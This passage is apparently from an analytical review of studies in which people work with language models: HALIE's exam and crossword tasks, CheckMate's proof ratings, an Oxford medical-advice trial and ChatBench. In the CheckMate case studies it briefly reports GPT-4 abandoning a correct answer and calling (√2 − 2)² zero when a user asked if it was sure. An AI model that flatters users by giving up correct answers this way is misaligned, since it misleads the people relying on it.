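| Metaphor writing | 32 | Wrote sentences based on a metaphor such as "time is money" |

The four models allowed comparisons by size and by instruction training. OpenAI had trained TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage to follow instructions. OpenAI's Davinci and AI21 Labs' Jumbo lacked that training. All four models were older than ChatGPT.

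### Question answering: one model helped a great deal

The exam had a pool of 30 MMLU questions, six from each of five subjects: global facts, nutrition, US foreign policy, college chemistry and miscellany. When the model was available, workers consulted it on 86% of questions. The results below cover only the questions on which they did.

| Model | Assisted score | Queries per question | Minutes per question | Helpfulness (1–5) |
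|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 1.78 | 1.36 | 4.60 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 2.32 | 1.67 | 3.26 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 2.57 | 1.77 | 3.84 |
| Davinci | 48% | 2.66 | 2.09 | 3.52 |

The assisted scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so TextDavinci's lead is clear, but the order of the other three could easily be due to chance. Instruction training probably explains much of the lead, since Davinci had no such training and its users scored 21 points lower.

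A regression in the paper's appendix estimates the workers' scores without a model at 54% for those assigned to TextDavinci and 46% to 49% for the other groups. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups may have differed in ability from the start. If so, TextDavinci's lead would be partly due to its users' greater ability.

That worry is probably unnecessary. The regression shows the same 8-point gain from using a model in all four groups. Evidently it was built on the assumption that every model helped equally, in which case it would have counted TextDavinci's extra help as extra ability in its users. The paper's simple averages allow a rough check. TextDavinci's group got 58% of all their questions right, with and without help. They sent 0.83 queries per question overall and 1.78 per question when they used the model, so they used it on about 0.83 ÷ 1.78 = 47% of questions.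 They scored 69% on those, so they must have scored about (58 − 0.47 × 69) ÷ 0.53 = 48% on the rest.

The same calculation gives 50% or 51% for the other three groups, so the four groups of workers seem to have been about equally good. This puts uplift at roughly 21 points with TextDavinci, 3 with Jumbo, 2 with TextBabbage and −2 with Davinci. These figures are approximate, partly because workers chose when to consult the model and may have skipped it on questions they found easy.

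Synergy was less consistent. Workers with TextDavinci did better than workers alone in all five subjects, but they beat TextDavinci alone only in global facts, chemistry and miscellany, not in nutrition or US foreign policy. In foreign policy, both TextDavinci and Davinci scored higher when given just the question text than when a person asked them for help.

### How much the two reversals prove

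The main claim depends mostly on two of the five subjects. In nutrition, TextBabbage scored lowest on its own but tied with TextDavinci for the highest assisted score. In US foreign policy, Jumbo was the worst model alone and Davinci the best, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues suggest that users may have been asking the models for relevant facts instead of the answer, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

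This is plausible, but chance is a simpler explanation. With six questions per subject, one more right answer raises a model's score by 17 points. If one model could answer 60% of all possible nutrition questions and another could answer 50%, the weaker model would score higher on a random six about 26% of the time and tie about 21% of the time. Four models in five subjects give 30 pairs to compare, so we should expect a few pairs to appear in the wrong order. The assisted scores use more answers, roughly 85 for each model and subject, but they are answers to the same six questions.

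Such reversals were in the minority, according to the HALIE paper. Over the whole exam, TextDavinci came first on accuracy, speed, number of queries, ease, fluency and helpfulness, so it would have been easy to choose as the assistant.

A later experiment also found that model-alone scores are a reasonable guide to assisted accuracy. *IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested five newer models on two other sets of questions, with a language model playing the user. The correlation between model-alone and assisted accuracy was 0.77 on one set and 0.87 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Five models are very few for a correlation, and simulated users may behave differently from people. Still, the "not always" in HALIE's headline claim seems right only in a modest sense. The model with the higher model-alone score was usually the better assistant, and HALIE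 was too small to measure the exceptions well.

### Crosswords: perceived helpfulness and actual accuracy

In the crossword task, each worker attempted one of five puzzles and could send messages to an "AI Teammate". The system passed only the latest message to the model, so the model had no information about the puzzle unless the worker included it in that message.

| Model | Helpfulness (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) | Correct letters |
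|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 3.65 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 3.14 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 2.30 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 2.26 | 55% |

TextDavinci comes first in every column, so the workers' ratings had some value. But workers found TextBabbage far more fluent than Jumbo and about as helpful, even though they filled in the fewest correct letters with it.

Workers rated TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but it led to significantly better accuracy on only one. On another, from the New York Times, people did worse with TextDavinci or TextBabbage than with the other two models. Lee and colleagues suspect that instruction training had made these models' answers sound confident even when they were wrong. For example, TextBabbage gave the United States as the winner of the 2018 World Cup, and TextDavinci gave Richard Nixon as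 the vice president who resigned.

This is better evidence than the exam reversals, but dividing 350 workers among four models and five puzzles leaves only 17 or 18 people per combination, too few to detect a moderate benefit reliably. TextDavinci may well have helped on some puzzles where its lead wasn't significant. The task also had no control group, so it can't show uplift.

Performance also varied with the kind of clue. Workers using TextDavinci solved 78% of clues that asked for factual knowledge but only 42% of those that involved wordplay. A single helpfulness rating given after half an hour combines both kinds of clue, so it doesn't show this difference.

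### Dialogue, summaries and metaphors

Workers in the dialogue task rated TextDavinci highest for making sense, seeming human and being interesting, but Davinci's replies were more often specific to what the worker had said (92% against 83%). When a user mentioned having a cat, TextDavinci produced five versions of the same question about its name, while Davinci's replies were more varied and occasionally made no sense. The paper reports that users were equally inclined to keep talking to either model and suggests that specificity was the reason. But it measured this inclination by the share of replies that did not put the user off, which was between 87% and 91% for all four models. When workers rated directly whether they would talk to the chatbot again, TextDavinci scored 4.09 out of 5 and Davinci 3.80.

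In the summarization task, workers changed TextDavinci's summaries least, by about 12 words each, and TextBabbage's most, by about 16. But outside raters judged TextBabbage's summaries the most faithful to the articles, finding that 89% contained nothing the article didn't support, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage had copied much longer stretches of the original text, which keeps a summary accurate but doesn't make it good. Lee and colleagues present this as a difference between the views of users and outsiders. The results in their appendix support another reading, because users also rated TextBabbage's summaries the most faithful, at 75% against 56%. The two groups agreed about faithfulness, but faithful summaries differed in how much editing they still needed.

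The summarization system also added each worker's corrected summaries to the next prompt. As workers went through ten articles, they had to edit TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more, which suggests that TextDavinci was better at adapting to what a worker wanted. A benchmark that scores each summary separately would not measure this adaptation.

The metaphor task was too small to support firm conclusions. Workers needed the least time with Davinci, about 36 seconds per sentence compared with 44 or 45 for the others, and outside raters liked those sentences best. Workers were slightly more satisfied with what they wrote with TextDavinci, but neither the satisfaction scores nor the outside ratings differed significantly between models.

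### Which findings depend on the models of 2022

The assisted scores reflect the models of the time, and so do many of the habits that workers developed. Davinci and Jumbo were built to continue a text, and they often responded to a question by repeating it. One Davinci user learned to type "cancer is caused by" instead of asking what causes cancer. For all four models, the share of prompts phrased as questions fell during the session. Users of a modern chatbot have little reason to learn to avoid questions. The harmful output was also partly a product of the time. Innocent crossword queries such as "japanese car" sometimes brought back sexually explicit text.

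In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the gap between model-alone and assisted performance had probably narrowed, because developers had begun training models specifically for conversation. The gap could also reverse, with assisted users scoring lower than the model alone. People using TextDavinci could often improve on its answers because it made many mistakes. If a model gets nearly every exam question right, a user can add almost nothing but can still change a correct answer to a wrong one.

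Later models still made confident mistakes, at least for a while. Stanford CRFM tried some of the original prompts on ChatGPT and Llama 2 and got answers that were more polite and better explained but still wrong. It also reports that people still found models contradicting themselves when asked the same thing twice. Those checks date from 2023 and covered selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem was. Other researchers have since run larger studies in which people answered exam questions with newer models.

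### Who reused HALIE

The most direct reuse is *IQA-EVAL*. Li and colleagues took HALIE's question-answering records, which they count as 3,641 interactions from 331 people, and asked whether a language model could replace the people. The simulated user received an exam question, put smaller questions to one of the original models, chose an answer and rated the help. The accuracy of the real and simulated users was as follows:

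| User | With TextDavinci | With TextBabbage | With Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| Claude | 67% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 47% | 53% |

GPT-4 is a poor substitute for a person here. It scored 83% with the same assistant that people used to score 52%, presumably because it already knew many of the answers. Claude and GPT-3.5 came closer to people's scores, but both did better with Davinci than with TextBabbage, whereas people did slightly worse with Davinci.

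Li and colleagues emphasize instead that the simulated users' ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.5 to 0.6, and somewhat more when the researchers told the model to imitate particular types of user, such as an expert. But the correlations were much lower when the language models rated conversations that real people had held (0.31 for helpfulness and 0.42 for fluency with GPT-3.5). The method is attractive because it is cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that their test on 1,000 further questions would have cost $5,000 with human participants.

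Lee and colleagues foresaw this use. They thought simulated users could be a cheap extension of their work, but only after a test with real people had established what the simulation should reproduce. Researchers don't always follow that order. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) describes a testbed in which a simulated analyst corrects an AI system. The paper sets the analyst's characteristics by hand instead of fitting them to human data, and leaves the study with people for later.

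Apart from the dataset, HALIE's main influence has been on the design of other studies. CheckMate, in which mathematicians rated an assistant step by step, drew on some of its ideas. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) summarized the framework and its measures but said that a general benchmark for human-model interaction remained largely unexplored. HALIE offered a way to build one, but nobody appears to have made it a regular test of new models.

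### HELM, from the same research center

The same center's widely used 2022 benchmark, HELM, involved no interaction. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 42 sets of tasks under the same conditions, measuring properties such as bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. Before HELM, a typical model had results on only 17.9% of the benchmark's core tasks, and HELM raised this to 96%. Six people worked on both HELM and HALIE. The HELM paper lists user experience among the things it did not measure and cites Lee's then-forthcoming work, so the two projects could have been combined into one evaluation.

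HELM instead grew on its own. Ecosyste.ms' *helm*, a directory entry for the software last updated in September 2025, lists 2,433 GitHub stars, 128 contributors and 16 releases. The Stanford team maintains leaderboards for recent models, including some for medicine and finance, and NVIDIA has published its own version of the code. One extension, *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), did involve people. It compared human and AI evaluators of how well models follow instructions, but the people only graded answers.

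The price of the original studies doesn't explain the difference. At the rates Lee and colleagues paid, the participants in all five HALIE tasks cost roughly $7,000, not counting the outside raters. HELM's first round cost $38,001 in fees to model providers and also used 19,500 GPU hours.

When a new model comes out, a HELM user changes the name of the model in a command and runs the same questions again. To add a fifth model to HALIE on equal terms, somebody would have to recruit about 85 more people for the exam and nearly 90 for the crosswords, and testing it on all five tasks would cost perhaps $1,750. That is affordable, but the new participants would not be comparable with those of 2022, because they would have years of experience with chatbots and might secretly use one in the half of the exam without help. A fair comparison would mean testing the old models again, if they were still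 available. HALIE's public code also includes interfaces only for question answering and crosswords, not for the other three tasks.

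## CheckMate: mathematicians rate an assistant step by step

CheckMate is an open-source website where a person works on a mathematical proof with a language model and then rates each of the model's replies. In most of HALIE's tasks, people rated the model once, after the session, so a single score covered both good and bad replies. Collins, Jiang and colleagues built CheckMate to examine the individual steps, and described it in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023; final version in PNAS, 2024). Volunteers, from undergraduates to professors of mathematics, tried three OpenAI models. Their ratings measure how correct and helpful the replies seemed to them, but not whether a model helped anyone prove more theorems, because nobody marked the proofs and nobody worked without a model.

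### One session

The theorems come from ProofWiki, a public collection of proofs at undergraduate level. Collins and colleagues chose 54 of them, nine from each of six topics. One asks for a proof that the arithmetic mean of some positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. A participant picks a topic and then goes through these steps:

1. They read a theorem and state, from 0 to 6, how confident they are of proving it alone.
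2. They chat with an unnamed model for up to 20 exchanges, asking whatever they like.
3. They go back over the conversation and rate each reply from 0 to 6, once for correctness and once for helpfulness.
4. They do the same with two other models, on a new theorem each time.
5. They rank the three models as assistants, with ties allowed.

On the correctness scale, 2 means several critical errors and 6 means completely correct. Replies with no mathematics, such as a response to a thank-you, get a 0. On the helpfulness scale, 3 is neutral and anything lower means the reply would do harm.

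When rating helpfulness, participants who already knew how to prove the theorem had to answer as if they were undergraduates seeing it for the first time. About 70% of the participants had a mathematics degree, according to Collins and colleagues, so many of the ratings are probably experts' guesses at what a student would find helpful.

### 261 rated exchanges

The study ran for two and a half weeks in April 2023 and produced 25 entries with 261 exchanges. The volunteers were unpaid and typically worked on three theorems. They sent a model 3.4 queries on average, and the longest conversation had 12 exchanges, below the limit of 20. Some complained about slow loading, which Collins and colleagues think may explain why people did so few problems.

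Only 15 rankings were complete, and five of those contained ties. GPT-4 came first most often and never last, while InstructGPT, which OpenAI had not designed for chat, did worst. The average correctness ratings are less tidy:

| Topic | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.00 | 4.56 | 3.71 |
| Group theory | 1.77 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| Linear algebra | 3.11 | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| Number theory | 3.16 | 3.55 | 3.15 |
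| Probability theory | 3.61 | 4.20 | 4.88 |
| Topology | 4.50 | 4.73 | 5.62 |

GPT-4 leads in only three of the six topics, and in algebra the order is reversed. Each average covers just two to seven problems, and no participant tried two models on the same theorem, so a model could score well because it was given an easy theorem. Collins and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions about individual topics.

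Across all the exchanges, the correlation between ratings of correctness and helpfulness was 0.83. A high correlation makes sense because a mathematical assistant has to be right to be useful. But the same person gave both ratings, one directly after the other, and someone who mistakes a wrong proof for a right one will probably rate it highly on both scales. The link between actual correctness and actual help could therefore be weaker.

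### A wrong proof that still helped

The most interesting replies are those whose two ratings differ. One participant asked GPT-4 about linear transformations, which turn the vectors of one space into vectors of another. The rank of a transformation is the dimension of the set of its outputs, and its nullity is the dimension of the set of vectors it turns into zero. For example, projecting three-dimensional space onto a plane has rank 2 and nullity 1. Rank and nullity always add up to the dimension of the starting space, a result called the rank-nullity theorem.

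The participant wanted to show that a transformation U between two n-dimensional spaces has the same rank and nullity as its transpose Uᵀ, the transformation whose matrix has the rows and columns of U swapped. GPT-4's reply, reproduced by Collins and colleagues, amounts to this:

1. By the rank-nullity theorem, rank(U) + nullity(U) = n and rank(Uᵀ) + nullity(Uᵀ) = n.
2. U and Uᵀ have the same column space, so their ranks are equal.
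3. The spaces involved have equal dimensions, so the nullities are equal too.

The reply then hit the study's length limit and stopped in the middle of a sentence.

Step 1 is right. Step 2 is false. For the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the column space is the horizontal axis, but the column space of the transpose is the vertical axis. The ranks are equal, but not for the reason GPT-4 gave. Step 3 doesn't follow either, because on the same n-dimensional space, a transformation that changes nothing has nullity 0, while one that turns every vector into zero has nullity n.

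A student could still build a correct proof from this. The row rank of a matrix equals its column rank, a standard result, so rank(U) = rank(Uᵀ). Step 1 then gives nullity(U) = n − rank(U) = n − rank(Uᵀ) = nullity(Uᵀ). The participant rated the reply 2 for correctness and 4, "somewhat helpful", for helpfulness. That seems fair for a reader who notices that step 2 is wrong. A reader who doesn't notice would come away with a false belief about column spaces and without the fact that the ranks are equal, which is the harder half of the problem.

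Replies could also be correct but not very useful. When a participant asked how to find "such polynomial", GPT-4 returned a long list of general advice about degrees and roots. Collins and colleagues use this reply to illustrate excessive length, but it also ended with a request for more specific information, so the question may not have given GPT-4 enough information to identify the polynomial. Some participants hadn't realized that the model had no access to the theorem unless they typed it in.

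### What people asked, and when they gave up

In more than 90% of first queries, people asked for a definition, asked a general question about the area, pasted in the whole problem, or asked for help with one step. Those with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem. Later queries were more varied. People asked why the model had taken a step or what a symbol meant, requested examples, and corrected mistakes. Participants often asked for definitions and rated the answers among the most helpful, but the models handled corrections badly.

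Collins and colleagues call the worst of these exchanges "frustration cycles". The participant pointed out an error, the model apologized, and its next answer still did not correct it. This could go on for several rounds before the participant gave up. A test that scores only first answers would not detect these cycles.

Average ratings also fell as conversations went on, which could happen even if the models' answers didn't get worse. People tended to stop when both ratings were above 4 or both were below 2. If those who got a good answer left early, the later averages would come mostly from conversations that had gone badly from the start.

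Participants sometimes improved a question before giving it to the model. Two of the 54 theorems turned out to be misstated. One stated that nˣ + nʸ = nᶻ has solutions only when n = 2, but n = 0 also works. Collins and colleagues left both in to see whether anyone would notice. Experienced participants tended to supply the missing condition from memory, and people sometimes typed only a theorem's name, so the model didn't always receive the faulty wording, as it would have in a static benchmark.

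### Raters who could not check the answer

The correctness ratings were sometimes wrong. Participants rated their confidence at the start of each problem, and some who doubted that they could prove a theorem gave a wrong proof the full 6 points. One such proof concerned the minimal polynomial of a matrix A, the lowest-degree polynomial that gives zero when A replaces the variable. The model started from a polynomial p with p(A) = 0 and claimed that the lowest-degree polynomial dividing p must be the minimal one. But a divisor of p need not give zero at A. For example, if A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, then p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) gives zero at A, but its divisor x − 1 does not.

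The University of Cambridge's *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots* states that less confident participants were more likely to accept wrong answers. The claim is believable, but the PNAS paper supports it with individual examples and gives no rates.

Checking takes effort as well as ability, and one participant admitted to often being too lazy to check a long proof. The same person had accepted a false error estimate during a conversation about approximating numbers by fractions, and noticed the mistake only in the final review. CheckMate makes people reread the whole conversation to rate it. Ordinary users have no reason to do this, so they may catch fewer mistakes than the participants did.

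### Three experts probe GPT-4

In addition to the ratings, the paper includes case studies in which three of its authors questioned GPT-4 at length. They knew which model they were using, chose their own problems and gave no scores. The case studies therefore can't be used to compare models, but they are good for finding out why a model fails.

William Hart, a number theorist, asked for a proof that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no whole-number solutions when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 saw that a must be odd, wrote it as 2k + 1, and correctly worked out that aⁿ has the form 1 + 2kn + 4s. It then mistakenly used this expression for 1 + aⁿ, dropping the extra 1. Hart had it try again many times, and each time the strategy was good but the proof contained a different algebra mistake. He concluded that high school algebra often held GPT-4 back more than the depth of the mathematics did.

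Wenda Li, a computer scientist who specializes in formal mathematics, tested GPT-4 for memorization by changing ProofWiki problems. Li dropped assumptions, asked for definitions and replaced variables with numbers, and GPT-4 mostly handled the changes well. But when Li asked whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² is greater than zero, GPT-4 apologized and changed its correct answer, saying that the value, which is about 0.34, was zero. Li suspected that human feedback had trained the model to treat the user as right. In the frustration cycles, by contrast, the user was right and the model didn't fix its answer.

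Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, used unusual problems that he could vary slightly to find where GPT-4's performance dropped. He asked for a set of at least five primes in which the number of members equals the smallest member. GPT-4 gave 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29, which is correct but strange, since most people would take the first five primes from 5 upwards. These five are evenly spaced, and Gowers thought GPT-4 had probably learned them from texts about evenly spaced primes. He then asked for at least six members. GPT-4 gave six primes starting with 7, which would have been correct with 29 added. When Gowers pointed out that 6 is not 7, GPT-4 tried to explain why no such set could exist.

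### What the design can and cannot measure

The sample is small and not very representative. The participants were volunteers from the authors' own contacts and mailing lists. The site stored no identifiers, so the number of participants is uncertain. The 261 exchanges are not independent, because each person contributed about ten.

The study had no control group, so even a larger sample would not let the ratings measure uplift. Participants' answers to the confidence question are the closest thing to a baseline, but they are only predictions. Someone who expected to fail might have found the proof after ten minutes with pen and paper. The study measures the experience of getting help, in unusual detail. One vote per conversation, as on Chatbot Arena, could not have separated the useful outline of the rank-nullity proof from its errors.

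Collins and colleagues call their dataset, MathConverse, preliminary. They suggest improving it by recruiting students who haven't yet solved the problems and by sending the conversations to outside graders. Outside grading would address the problem that some raters couldn't recognize a wrong proof, but neither change would add a control group.

### Mathematicians and models since GPT-4

Current models no longer have GPT-4's trouble with algebra. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and in October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, no longer separates the best models. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported a score of 97.6% on its top tier. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 research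 mathematicians wrote 100 questions and concluded that exercise-style questions based on published research had reached their limit as a test of the best models. Raters would presumably give a current model 6 for correctness nearly every time on CheckMate's undergraduate theorems. Harder theorems would bring back differences between models' scores, but fewer raters could tell whether a proof was right.

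A computer can do part of that checking if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) studied people translating ordinary proofs into Lean, and included an unassisted condition, which CheckMate lacked. Seven participants each got six problems with written proofs. They did three in one week without AI and three in another week with any AI tools they liked, in random order. Three coauthors then graded whether the statement and the proof were both correct.

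Access to the tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50), or about six more successes in the 21 assisted attempts. This interval is probably too narrow, because the statistical model accounts for differences in skill and difficulty but not for differences in how much the tools help each person. The effect on time was too uncertain to interpret, with an interval from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower.

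It is also unclear how much of the gain came from language models. In the week without AI, participants had only a text editor and the Lean compiler. The tool one of them missed most was LeanSearch, which finds existing theorems from a plain-language description. A control group with its usual search tools might have done better. The trial took place in mid-2025, before AI coding agents became common, and participants translated known proofs rather than discovering new ones. Collins, Frieder and colleagues recorded more than 80 hours of screen video but did not ask participants to rate each reply.

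Other recent studies use different parts of this design. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), people learned mathematics from several models, rated them from 1 to 10 and then gave an answer that the researchers could mark. However, these users were being tutored and were not mathematicians proving theorems. *Soohak* (2026) gave the same 79 problems to people without AI and to models alone. The people had about four and a half hours and could use the internet and ordinary mathematical software. The study had no third group of people working with a model, so it could not calculate uplift or synergy.

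Most of the other work resembles the expert case studies more than the ratings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, described how people steered an AI system to a proof in homogenization theory, for example by breaking the problem into smaller goals. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) gave a similar account for error bounds in numerical integration and also recorded the failures. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) notes that the number of such accounts is growing. These accounts show what is possible in a successful project, but not how often projects succeed. Google DeepMind's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) openly presents selected successes from professional mathematicians who used the system in their own research, and adds that others found it less effective.

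Surveys reach more people but don't test anything. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) asked young mathematicians how they use AI day to day, and warns against treating the answers as rigorous data. None of these studies repeats CheckMate's combination of unnamed models, ratings of every reply and a final ranking by mathematicians. A researcher could add a new model to the published code with a few changes, but would still need new volunteers, harder theorems and graders able to check the proofs.

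## Medical advice and exam questions: models alone, with real users and with simulated users

Two studies much larger than CheckMate tested models alone, people alone and people with a model on the same tasks, so they can measure both uplift and synergy. In a medical trial at the University of Oxford, people with a chatbot were worse at naming a patient's condition than people without one. In ChatBench, a Microsoft Research study based on exam questions, a chatbot usually helped, but people using the stronger of two models scored lower than that model alone in four of five subjects. Both studies needed hundreds of paid participants, and many researchers now have a language model play the user instead. Simulated users cost less, but they tend to be more cooperative and make fewer mistakes than real people.

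### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Researchers at Oxford recruited 1,298 people, selected to match the demographics of UK adults. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors and decided what condition the patient might have and where the patient should seek care. One scenario described a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). The researchers used Dynabench, the platform Facebook had built for fooling models, to help run the study.

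Participants were in four random groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group could use any other source, such as a search engine. The main results, from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, an article on a German technology news site, were as follows:

| Task | Models alone | People with a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant condition | 94.9% | 34.5% at most | 47% |
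| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | About 43% | About 43% |

For naming conditions, uplift was about −12 points at best and synergy was about −60. With roughly 325 people per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is at most about 8 points, so the negative uplift is unlikely to be due to chance. For choosing care, uplift was about zero. Even copying the model's advice perfectly would have gained participants only 13 points, because the models were much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions.

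*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes the control group as having "no AI at all", but its members could still search the internet. The result therefore means that chatbots did worse than people's usual sources, not worse than no help.

### Where the information was lost

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so in 65% to 73% of cases, a drop of 22 to 30 percentage points. The participants then gave a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, a further drop of 30 to 39 points.

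The first loss happened partly because participants didn't know which details mattered. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The models also contributed by sometimes giving misleading answers. According to Bean and colleagues, small changes in the wording of a question could lead to very different advice.

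The second loss is larger and perhaps more surprising, since the right answer was already on the screen, though often next to wrong ones. Bean and colleagues found that replies mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. If a reply lists four possible conditions and only one is relevant, it counts as naming a relevant condition, but the participant still has to choose among the four. The figure of 65% to 73% therefore overstates how useful the replies were.

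Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the model-alone result was "somewhat misleading", because people with medical expertise and experience with language models had probably written the queries. This is a fair objection to calling 94.9% the performance of a model without people, because somebody had already selected and described the symptoms, which is a large part of a doctor's work. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot.

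Scores on MedQA, a set of questions from medical exams, were also a poor predictor of users' results in the trial. The models' exam scores were higher than the users' scores in 26 of 30 comparisons, and exam scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to user scores below 20%.

### Newer models and users with medical training

The three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and real users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but with scripted and simulated patients. It shows whether a model tries to get the missing information, but not whether a real patient would supply it.

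In one script, the patient first writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Later messages reveal diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and abnormal breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. All three models first gave home-care advice, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. Across four scripts and three models, 9 of the 12 first replies contained home-care advice. The other three replies were to a patient who wrote "chest hurt", and all of them listed warning signs and asked questions.

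A general instruction to ask a few important questions before giving advice reduced the 9 cases to 0. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and experimental condition, so the counts are only a demonstration. Still, they suggest that developers could reduce the first of the two losses by changing how a model starts a consultation. This seems less likely to help a patient choose among several suggested conditions.

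People with medical training can get much more from a model than the public can. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the scores were 85.3% and 0%. The overall gain of 45 points is much larger than in the Oxford trial. The trials used different cases, so training may not explain all of the difference, but students are better able than the public to recognize which symptoms matter and which of the model's suggestions fit those symptoms.

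### ChatBench: exam questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) uses 396 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark from which HALIE had used only 30. The questions cover mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios, in which the reader judges whether people's actions are wrong. Earlier reviewers had checked the questions for errors, and Chang and colleagues checked them again.

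The main study had 650 participants from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, each of whom worked on one area. They answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Half had to try each of the nine questions alone before using the chatbot, and the other half could use it immediately. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. They could write whatever they liked to the chatbot but could not copy and paste the question.

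To get the model-alone score, Chang and colleagues gave the model the full question and answer options 50 times per question and let it reply freely. The results below are for participants who could use the chatbot immediately. The scores of people alone differ between the two halves of the table because different people used each model.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone | Llama alone | People with Llama |
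|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o gave people an uplift of 14 to 29 points in mathematics and physics, but synergy was negative, between −7 and −21 points. In moral scenarios, people with GPT-4o did slightly better than people or GPT-4o alone, but neither this nor any other positive synergy figure in the table is statistically significant.

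How researchers test the model alone can change whether synergy is positive or negative. HALIE and many benchmarks require the model to reply with only a letter, which leaves it no room to work through a problem. Under that rule, GPT-4o scored 49% in high school mathematics. Participants with GPT-4o scored 70%, so synergy appears to be 21 points. When GPT-4o could reply freely, as it can for ordinary users, it scored 85% alone, and synergy was −15 points. The second comparison is the right one here because the participants' chatbot could also reply freely.

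### Why the gap between the two models shrank

Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o alone scored about 25 points higher than Llama alone. The gap between the two models' users was 9 points among people who used the chatbot immediately and 5 points among those who tried the question first. GPT-4o's users scored higher in every subject in both groups, except for a tie at 90% in elementary mathematics among people who tried the question first.

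When people used the chatbot immediately, GPT-4o's average fell from 85% alone to 75% with a person, while Llama's rose from 61% to 67%. Nearly all of Llama's gain came from moral scenarios, where people did well without help and Llama did poorly alone. Using Llama alone for mathematics and physics, and people alone for moral scenarios, would also have averaged 67%, so the rise doesn't show that people and Llama achieved much together.

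The people assigned to Llama also scored about 3 points higher without help, probably by chance. Uplift, which takes this into account, averaged about 20 points with GPT-4o and 8 points with Llama. The 12-point difference is still half the gap between the models alone, and it could matter to a company choosing between a large model and a cheap one. But the model-alone scores correctly identified the better assistant.

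Predictions for individual questions were much worse. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been around 0.9 if people had reproduced the model's results, even with the small number of answers per question.

The conversations help to explain this. In only 34% did the participant ask nearly the same question as the benchmark, get an answer and submit it. Many left out information that they needed to include, such as a number in a mathematics problem. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a participant gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone always got right. GPT-4o had given the participant the right answer in only 36% of them. It had given no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. (Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations,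 so these figures are approximate.)

In ChatBench, about two thirds of these failures occurred before the participant had a right answer to accept, whereas in the Oxford trial at least half of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The difference makes sense, because copying one letter from a reply is easier than choosing from a list of possible illnesses.

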